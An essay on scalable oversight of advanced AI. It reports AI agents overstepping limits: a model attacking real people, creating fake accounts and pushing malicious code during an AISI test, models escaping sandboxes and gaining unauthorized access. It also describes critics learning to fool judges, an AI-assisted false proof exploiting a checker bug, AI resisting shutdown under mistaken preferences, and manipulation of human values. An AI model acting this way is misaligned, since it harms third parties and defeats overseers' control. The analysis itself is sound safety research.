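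Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which they rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy held near its peak instead of collapsing. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for matching the known answers.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations and accusing its opponent of misreading the question. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

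In a separate test, the researchers trained the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. But when they rewarded it instead for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent. A superintelligence could have the same difficulty convincing people of a true but surprising conclusion.

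These experiments are closer than a one-time quiz to how developers might use a weak overseer. But the problems still had a single correct answer, and the judge came from the same model family as the system it judged. Human overseers would have different weaknesses, which could be harder or easier to exploit.

### A widening gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well oversight would work as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseer has a rating of G and the system trying to defeat it has a rating of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

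1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with an equal rating has a 50% chance of succeeding. If it is 400 points behind, its chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, so the odds are 10 to 1 against it. If it is 800 points behind, the odds are 100 to 1 against it.

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for escaping oversight in several games. They compared these with the model's general ability, measured roughly by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers. They expected ratings in a game to rise steadily with general ability, except for a plateau at each end. Below some minimum ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements don't help. At the top, a model plays so well that it has nothing left to improve, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe, who always draw. Both plateaus appeared in a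 simple counting game.

A 400-point lead in general ability therefore doesn't always mean 10-to-1 odds in a game. Suppose the overseer and its opponent are evenly matched when their general ability is equal, and each extra point of ability adds half a point to the opponent's skill at escaping oversight. A 400-point lead in general ability then gives the opponent only a 200-point lead in the game, and the overseer wins about 24% of the time.

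People might also oversee a much stronger model in stages, starting with a model they trust and having it oversee a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, they trust the stronger model and have it oversee the next. Every step must succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' chances of success to get the chance that the whole process works.

For example, suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer, and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage when both sides have equal ability. If every point of general ability adds one point in the game, the first overseer has a 50% chance against the final system. If the first overseer instead checks a model halfway between them, which then checks the final system, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step. It wins each step 76% of the time and both steps 58% of the time. With four steps, the chance of winning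 each rises to 85%, but the chance of winning all four is only 52%. If the game favors neither side, adding the halfway model lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each of four games. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they got these results:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
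|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the final system gets stronger. Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the figures for the other games, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by choosing sides at random. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

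In the single-step experiments, better judges did better in Debate, and judging did not get harder as the debaters improved. This would be very encouraging if it held for a superintelligence, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult throughout. The better judges may have done better only because they knew more of the answers, an advantage they would lose on questions that only the debaters could answer.

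Engels and colleagues also calculated the figures for chains without testing any actual chains. They ran single contests between models, fitted straight lines to the ratings and used these to estimate what a series of steps would achieve. Multiplying the chances assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. In practice, a model that had evaded its overseer might deliberately approve a successor with the same bad goals. The models also acted as villains only because they were instructed to, and in Wargames another AI narrated the story and decided who had won. The percentages are best read as an illustration of how success could shrink over a series of imperfect steps.

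Overseers would have to pass the test repeatedly if developers kept building stronger systems. Engels and colleagues describe a "control half life", the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to half. If each round of oversight succeeds 90% of the time and any failure is permanent, the chance of getting through seven rounds is about 48%.

### If people are needed but can't keep up

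The experiments measured how well certain checks work. None of them tested whether a superintelligence stays reliable without checks. Poor results for human overseers therefore don't refute the claim that a superintelligence needs human oversight, because it could need checks that humans can't provide.

But suppose a superintelligence can stay reliable only if people can catch its errors, and people can't catch the errors of any system beyond a certain level of ability. Then no superintelligence beyond that level can stay reliable, however carefully its builders design it. Requiring a person to approve its decisions would satisfy a rule about human oversight without giving the protection the rule was meant to provide.

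How good the overseer must be depends on the number of decisions and how much harm a mistake would do. In the example of 1,000 changes with a 0.1% risk each, the overseer would have to catch 99% of the harmful errors for a 99% chance that none get through. The people in Recchia and colleagues' first study fell far short of that, but they were amateurs with a few minutes per question. Trained specialists with good tools would probably do much better, though they would also be overseeing a far more capable system.

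People who believe human checks are necessary therefore have the most reason to worry about these results. The need for oversight is not evidence that it will work. Until someone shows that it does, their view implies that developers should not build systems too capable for people to check. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could stay reliable without people can accept the same results without drawing that conclusion.

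## Errors in deployed AI systems and who caught them

The researchers who tested those overseers knew the right answers in advance, but when an AI system does real work, somebody has to notice its mistakes without already knowing the answers. Several well-documented cases from 2026 show how such mistakes were caught and how long it took, although some came from research or testing rather than products on sale.

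### A sign error in three papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within 24 hours. A sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), adds that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct the statement of a result.

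This correction came much faster than most in psychology, and it reached the work that depended on the mistake, which failed replications in psychology rarely do.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is weak evidence for computer checking, because all three withdrawals came from a single error. An error placed in a manuscript at random would have about a 55% chance of landing in one without Lean code.

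### What a proof checker guarantees

We have better reasons to trust a proof checker. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel does the checking. If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Checking a proof doesn't require the ability to find it, so a simple program can check proofs from a system far more capable than any person.

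But the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena shows a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would do little harm, because the kernel would reject any proof of a false statement. A misstatement that happened to be true would be more dangerous. For example, if a typing error required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would hold trivially and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

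A person who knows Lean could spot either mistake in seconds, but in advanced mathematics the statement alone can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The AI company Axiom used its system to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The statement relies on about 5,600 crucial lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest of these, and thinks the best evidence for the definitions is that the proof works. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. This is evidence about what the definitions mean that doesn't require a human to read them, but it's weaker for theorems that could stay true under a slightly wrong definition.

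A paper can also contain results that its code doesn't prove. Xena counts about 38 theorems, among 290 of OpenAI's with Lean code, where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture has a similar gap. The conjecture was that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also say there are infinitely many, which this check doesn't cover.

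People also overstate what their own files prove. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's review of the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six different kernels accepted all 26 files, yet thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. More kernels wouldn't have helped, because the errors were in the English text, which kernels don't check.

A written proof and its formal version can reach the same statement by different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. This doesn't undermine the theorem if its formal statement is right, but someone who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that Lean never checked.

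### When the checker was wrong

Lean's kernel can also have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later.

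Nanoda, a second, independently written checker, had also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed the main kernel. De Moura is more optimistic, because the false proof needed two separate bugs to pass both checkers, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs in a newer version.

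The case shows why multiplying the error rates of independent checkers can understate the risk from an AI system. If two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in a million, and their errors are independent, a random false proof gets past both only one time in a trillion. But an AI system searching for something the checkers will accept could find one that does. Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

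Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which Anthropic's model Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy human supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) notes that this proof assumes set theory is consistent and relies on the official kernel to check it. We still have to start by trusting something, as Löb's theorem would lead us to expect, but here we start with mathematical assumptions and software rather than a person's verdict on each proof.

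### When the answer key was wrong

In physics, an AI system exposed mistakes by the people grading it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists. Each problem had an answer that was easy to check but hard to guess, and a world expert could typically solve one in a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, got 49 right.

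Astra's score initially appeared lower because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. People knew where to look for the errors because Astra's answers differed from the key, though it had not been reviewing the experts' work.

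The corrected key also revealed errors by a weaker model, GLM 5.3, which failed 29 of the 50 problems when it had web access. In one set of linked problems, it made a sign error early and carried it through the rest, much as the error in OpenAI's manuscript had spread to two others.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found bad answer keys on a larger scale. It audited 98 rejected answers to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. It attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the test, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. The model was therefore not at fault in 92% of the cases, almost exactly the same share as in the earlier example of a weaker critic.

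If developers had used the faulty answer key for training, they would have penalized right answers and rewarded the model for repeating human mistakes. An outside check can therefore make a system less reliable when the check is less accurate than the system.

But comparing answers can't expose mistakes that Astra and the experts both make. If Astra had repeated an expert's error, the researchers would have marked its answer correct. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

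Chandra and colleagues still think physicists need to guide the agents, because current agents lack a physicist's sense of which problems are interesting. They say they base this view on their own experience and can't quantify it. The view is also about which problems to work on, and that choice can't be checked against an answer key.

### An agent that acted outside its test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The team then found that agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs.

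Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the errors in the UK AISI cybertesting incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it made them in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

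The security team could tell from network traffic that something was wrong without understanding the agents' reasoning, which is encouraging for weak overseers. However, the hour is counted from when the team noticed the transfers, so it leaves out any earlier misbehavior.

Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation, so the attack may have come from a factual error rather than a failure of values. If so, better information should have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation in simulated versions of the original evaluation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Much of the problem therefore seems to have been what the model was willing to do for its task.

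Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, since an overseer who reads "these people are simulated" may mistake a dangerous decision for an innocent misunderstanding. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may be the cause, or the models may have recognized that they were being tested. If they did, their good behavior is weaker evidence of how they would act elsewhere.

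### Pausing and halting

OpenAI has twice paused work after a containment failure. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to isolate it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Whatever OpenAI changed in August did not prevent a second failure in September.

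During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make equally rigorous arguments for AI.

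In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the new safeguards. Leading models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. For other problems, a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

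The automatic stop needs no human decision, but it responds only to problems that OpenAI has anticipated. The halt order can deal with any problem, but someone has to notice it in time, just as the nurse in the hospital example has to recognize the overdose. Even after the order, an agent that took ten actions a second could take 350 more before it stopped.

Commercial pressure can also weaken the motive to stop. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026), so it wants several labs to accept the same limits.

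### Watching the model and questioning the staff

If a model's stated reasons can mislead an overseer, it would help to see the model's internal activity. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text. Jack Lindsey (2026), writing for the company's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. For now, they can only supplement checks on what a model does.

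Overseers may also lose track of the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm people long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

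Their remedy is to examine the researchers. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a change to the way a model trains, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. Together, they would need to thoroughly understand its design and how the code behaves, and know the main findings well. They wouldn't have to explain the model's inner workings any better than the rest of the field can. If they failed, work on that contribution would stop, along with any release that depended on it, until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its permission to release anything.

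Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check more carefully when they know they may be audited, and cite an experiment in which accountability reduced automation bias. They propose audits but do not report a trial of them.

Audits would be better at finding a general loss of understanding than a rare flaw. Suppose a laboratory produces 1,000 contributions and auditors examine 20 at random. If there are 100 that nobody understands, the auditors have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only one contribution contains a dangerous flaw, they have a 2% chance of examining it, and its authors might understand the design well without having noticed the flaw.

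Bodkin and colleagues also claim, too strongly, that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. A mathematician who understands what a theorem states can reasonably accept it because a reliable kernel has checked the proof. The argument is stronger for work that has no such checker, which includes most AI research.

### Errors that nobody has found

A laboratory can also overlook its own incidents for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. It contained the fourth incident, which had happened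 in January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but a search that caught only 80% of such incidents would have a 41% chance of finding all four. All four also came from tests built by the same company, so a different kind of incident might be harder to spot. Claude might also share the blind spots of the models it was reviewing.

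| What went wrong | How it came to light | How soon | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts | OpenAI announced it | Within a day of release | Withdrawal of three papers |
| False proof accepted by Lean | A person reduced it to a contradiction | Three days after publication | A fix to the kernel |
| Errors in TheoPhysEval's answer key | A model's answers disagreed with it | During grading | The experts, who revised their solutions |
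| Attacks during AISI's test | Security staff saw unusual data transfers | Contained about an hour after discovery | Containment, then better security and monitoring |
| Claude's unauthorized access in January | Staff were gathering files for an outside evaluator | About seven months later | Notice to those affected and a wider search |

Most of these errors came to light through something other than the system that made them, but this doesn't show that AI systems can't find their own errors. The public record leaves out most successful self-correction, because nobody writes a news story when a model fixes a wrong sign in its own draft. It also leaves out every error that both the system and its overseers missed, which included Claude's January incident until August.

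We also can't work out error rates from these cases, because we chose them for being recent and well documented. Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is only 0.4%, but the manuscripts may contain other errors. OpenAI also chose what to publish. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, compared with the 372 in the release.

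None of these systems was a superintelligence. Once someone pointed out a wrong sign, a missing check or a fake account, people could see the error for themselves. They may not be able to do that with the mistakes of a far more capable system.

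## Whether the overseer has to be human

People noticed most of those errors, but often by doing work that a machine could have done. A program can watch network traffic for unusual transfers, and one AI system can compare its answers with another's. The case for a human overseer is much stronger on questions of value than on questions of fact.

### Questions of fact

A check on a factual claim works because it brings in information about the world, and people are only one source of that information. A blood test can show that a diagnosis is wrong, and Lean's kernel can reject a faulty proof. People can be useful here because they seem less likely than a second model to share the first model's errors, but an experiment can also provide an independent check.

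Some facts are about people themselves. To find out whether a painkiller works, researchers ask patients how much pain they are in, because nobody has a better way to measure it. The patients supply evidence without judging the research.

Other factual questions have no quick test. A developer might need to know whether a safety method will still work on a much more capable model, but trying it could be dangerous. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, points out that developers can still evaluate similar claims in easier cases, such as short-range forecasts or safety arguments for less risky systems.

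If AI systems did better than people on these easier cases, developers would have some reason to prefer them as judges of the harder ones. That reason would be weaker if the answers were scored only against experts' opinions, because a model that understood the subject better than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them. The tests would also have to be large. Suppose ten models each pick the better research proposal in each of 100 pairs, and the best model agrees with the experts on 60. If all ten were guessing at random, the best would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

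### Learning what people want

An AI could perhaps learn people's values once, store them and protect the copy. An agent that judges every change by its present goals has a reason to do this. But the copy would go out of date if people changed their minds, and it might not cover situations nobody had faced when the AI learned the values.

In 1950 doctors considered a patient dead when the heart and breathing had stopped for good. Ventilators could later keep a heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting such patients as dead. An AI that had learned its values in 1950 could have gone on applying the old rule. It could also have predicted, perhaps correctly, what people would decide once they had thought about ventilators, but testing that prediction would have required asking people.

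The AI might not have to ask people very often. Suppose it predicts their answers to thousands of questions about what they want, and 5% of its predictions have become wrong. Asking people 60 of those questions, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one mistake. If only one prediction in 10,000 is wrong, the same survey has a 0.6% chance of exposing a mistake, even if that mistake would be disastrous.

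If people's values can change, information about those values has to keep coming from people. This is a weaker requirement than human oversight. People could answer the survey, and a program could compare their answers with the AI's predictions and trigger a correction when they differ.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) explains why an AI might want a person to be able to stop it. In the paper's model, an AI is considering an action worth *u* to a person. The person knows *u*, but the AI doesn't. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

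If the AI acts at once, the expected value is the average of *u*. If it switches itself off, the value is zero. If it waits, the person allows the action only when *u* is positive, so the expected value is the average of max(*u*, 0). Waiting can't be worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the AI thinks the action could be good or bad. For example, if the AI gives the action a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once has an expected value of 2 and waiting has an expected value of 6.

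The AI in this game defers because the person knows something it doesn't, not because it values obedience. Its incentive to defer disappears once it is certain what the person wants, which is a problem if it is wrong. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that an AI with a mistaken model of people's preferences may ignore an instruction to shut down.

The incentive also shrinks if the person makes mistakes. Suppose an AI wants to take an action worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the AI is right that it is good with probability *p*. A person who reviews the action errs with probability *e*, independently of the AI. Blocking the action is worth zero. The expected values are:

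- acting: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1)
- deferring: 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*)

Deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, if the person makes fewer mistakes than the AI. This would rarely be true if the AI were a superintelligence.

The answer changes when a bad action costs far more than a good one gains. Here are the values when the AI is right 95% of the time and the person errs 10% of the time:

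| | A bad action costs 10 | A bad action costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | 9 | −40.5 |
| Deferring to the person | 8.5 | 3.55 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

With the larger loss, the person is worth having despite making twice as many mistakes as the AI, because blocking a good action loses only 10, while stopping a bad one prevents a loss of 1,000. But if the person's error rate, *e*, is above about 16%, doing nothing is better than deferring to them.

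The example also assumes that the AI's mistakes don't influence the person's. Suppose the AI argues so well that the person approves half of the bad actions while still blocking 10% of the good ones. Deferring is then worth −16.45, which is better than letting the AI act alone but much worse than doing nothing.

As the AI improves, a human overseer who errs 10% of the time eventually becomes a burden. If a bad action does 1,000 units of harm, this happens once the AI is wrong less than about once in 900 actions. If a bad action does a million units of harm, the AI has to be wrong less than about once in 900,000. To be 95% confident of that from its record alone, we would need to see about 2.7 million actions in a row without a bad one, and that record would be weak evidence if the AI later changed itself. So an overseer can be worth keeping even if the AI is extremely reliable, because nobody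 knows how often it is wrong.

The overseer in this arithmetic doesn't have to be human. In the 1,000-point example, replacing the person with an AI checker that had independent errors and an error rate of 2% would raise the value of deferring from 3.55 to 8.31. Requiring the person's approval as well would lower it slightly, to 8.28, because the loss from blocking more good actions would outweigh the gain in safety. If a bad action lost 10,000 points, however, the value would be −0.69 with the AI checker alone and 7.38 with both. Adding a person to a better checker can therefore help when the stakes are high enough and the two make different mistakes.

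### Later oversight games

In the original game, the person understands the proposed action perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) drops this assumption and lets the person and the AI each see things that the other can't. Even an AI that shares a perfectly rational person's goals will then sometimes do better by not letting the person stop it. For instance, an AI might know from a log file that an update is safe, while a person who can't see the file would block it. Letting the two communicate never lowers the best result they can achieve together, but it can make the AI defer less often. A superintelligence would know a great deal that its overseers didn't, so its refusal to wait for them wouldn't prove that it had bad goals, but they would have no easy way to tell whether it did.

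*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a series of decisions instead of just one. At each step, the AI chooses to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses to trust the AI or oversee it. The person can change the action only if the AI asks while the person is overseeing, so nobody can stop the AI if it chooses to act.

Their main theorem states that if the AI gains by acting where it would otherwise have asked, the person doesn't lose. The theorem assumes that a shared measure of value ties the AI's interests to the person's, and that the person doesn't benefit simply from being asked more often. The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the person the same reward. The theorem is then true almost by definition, and the hard part is building an AI with that reward. If each player's reward can differ from a common one by up to κ at every step, the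 person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 4, which is 400 times the maximum difference at a single step.

Overman and Bayati tried the game on a simulated grid. An agent learned an efficient route to a goal, then the researchers put lava across the route in three places. The simulated overseer could recognize lava but didn't know where the goal was, so it replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. After 2,500 rounds of training, violations had fallen from about 15% to zero, and the agent still reached the goal. The rate of intervention fell from about 50% to 28%.

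This illustrates how an overseer can prevent harm without being able to do the job. A passenger who can't drive can still shout when the car is heading for a wall. But the overseer in the experiment always recognized the danger, while a superintelligence might create dangers that look harmless to people. The overseer was also a computer program. In a second experiment, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, a language model filled the human's role. The game shows how an AI could learn when to ask for help, but the help doesn't have to come from a person.

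### Extending human values to new cases

Carlsmith thinks AI systems will often have to extend a human concept to a case it doesn't clearly cover, as the Harvard committee did. His example is whether medical experiments on pigs are wrong. There may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to such a case, but people care how an AI does it. He therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy, meaning reasoning that people would endorse on reflection. Teaching it may be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them chemistry.

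Carlsmith expects a superintelligence to know very well how people would reason about a new case. The problem is making it reason that way when it could reason differently. Training it to do so is difficult because experiments can't show whether an ethical judgment is right. Developers can grade an AI's forecasts by waiting to see what happens, but if they grade its ethics by what most people think, most people may be wrong. People also disagree, so somebody has to decide whose reasoning the AI should follow.

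He doesn't conclude that an AI has to get philosophy exactly right. Seeing that killing everyone is wrong doesn't require subtle ethics, and people have survived many philosophical mistakes. An AI that is unsure can often ask. In ordinary cases, an AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty might behave much as an honest person would.

Manipulation worries Carlsmith more. Suppose an AI adviser knows a thousand true facts about an election and can predict how a voter will react to each. It can determine that person's vote without lying, by choosing which ten facts to mention. People don't have a settled view of when this becomes manipulation. The AI can't safely settle the question by asking the voter, because it could influence that answer in the same way. Carlsmith considers the problem urgent because people will probably be relying on such systems while still trying to solve it.

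### When the human standard moves

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2023) worries that AI systems may reason badly about philosophy and that almost nobody is working on the problem. (Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress.) The post describes the views of four unnamed people in AI safety. One expects to copy human minds into computers and leave the philosophy to the copies. Another is confident of a solution but has been too busy to publish it. The other two take the problem seriously but spend most of their time on other work. In an interview with Forethought, a research organization, Wei Dai discussed a related question, whether AI systems' wisdom will lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science, where developers can often check the answers.

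Wei Dai also argued, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), that AI could corrupt human values. An AI that sincerely tries to please people might do this by accident, by finding something as irresistible as an addictive game or a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. It might also give people so much power so quickly that their moral ideas no longer fit their situation. Other AI systems might corrupt people's values on purpose.

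If Wei Dai is right, asking people what they want could fail without anyone noticing. The survey of 60 questions would show perfect agreement between an AI and people whose values the AI had already changed. We could compare people's answers with records from before they used the AI, but a difference wouldn't prove corruption. Attitudes to slavery changed greatly between 1750 and 1900, and few people now think the earlier attitudes were better. Somebody has to judge the reasons for a change to tell whether it was moral progress or corruption, and the people available to judge may be the ones whose values have changed.

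This weakens the argument that people are a reliable fixed point for an AI's values, but it doesn't show that an AI would be a better one. An AI whose values drifted along with its users' would have the same problem. It might help to consult people who had used the AI very little, or to give people time to think about a decision before the AI acts on it.

One commenter replied to Wei Dai that good philosophy needs regular feedback from reality, and that building a company had taught them more than thinking in isolation. Wei Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had cleared up that way. The commenter's advice could help with questions about how people behave, but a successful company isn't evidence about whether it is wrong to experiment on pigs. Another commenter argued that if these questions have no right answers, people should decide which methods of answering them they endorse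 before handing the work to smarter agents. That is a good reason for people to do some of the philosophy themselves, even if slowly.

### Whether AI could become the better philosopher

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. *Can AI do philosophy?* gives a chance of perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and says that AI would probably get closer than humans do even if it didn't find them. Humans learned to do some philosophy even though evolution selected them for reproduction. Developers can train AI systems for philosophy directly, and a world with many capable systems would have plenty of intelligence to use on improving the training.

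One plan in the essay resembles the chains of overseers in scalable oversight. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, which may be easier than reasoning that well themselves. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. As with those chains, every step has to succeed. The plan could also produce systems that argue very well from bad premises. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the ideal Kantian, who bases ethics on duties, might be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, who bases it on well-being.

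The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed another plan, in which developers train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. The developers would see which systems did best on questions with known answers, such as forecasts, and then trust those systems on philosophy. This seems better than choosing the system whose moral views the developers like. But the way of reasoning that best predicts the weather may not help a system judge whether fairness matters more than happiness.

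Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AI systems on the questions where they converge. Their agreement would be weak evidence if they had all learned from the same human writing, because nine AI judges can provide only as much evidence as two independent ones. Agreement between systems with very different training would be stronger evidence.

Much of the disagreement with Carlsmith depends on moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks. If moral realism is true, people can be wrong about morality as they can be about the age of the Earth, and a better reasoner might correct them. If morality depends on human attitudes, the AI's task is to represent those attitudes faithfully. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would be easier, because we could in principle check what people would want in other circumstances. That seems too optimistic, since nobody can check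 what people would want after a thousand years of reflection, even if we can check what they want after a week.

Even if moral realism is true and AI is the better philosopher, it doesn't follow that people should hand over the decision. They might not be able to tell that the AI had reached the truth, and the AI might know what was right and not do it.

### What ants would ask for

An AI can ask people about a new case only if they can understand the question. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers what happens when they can't. Nobody can give an example of an option humans can't conceive, so he imagines that ants once managed to align humans with their interests, and tells the story through the memoirs of several humans who served them.

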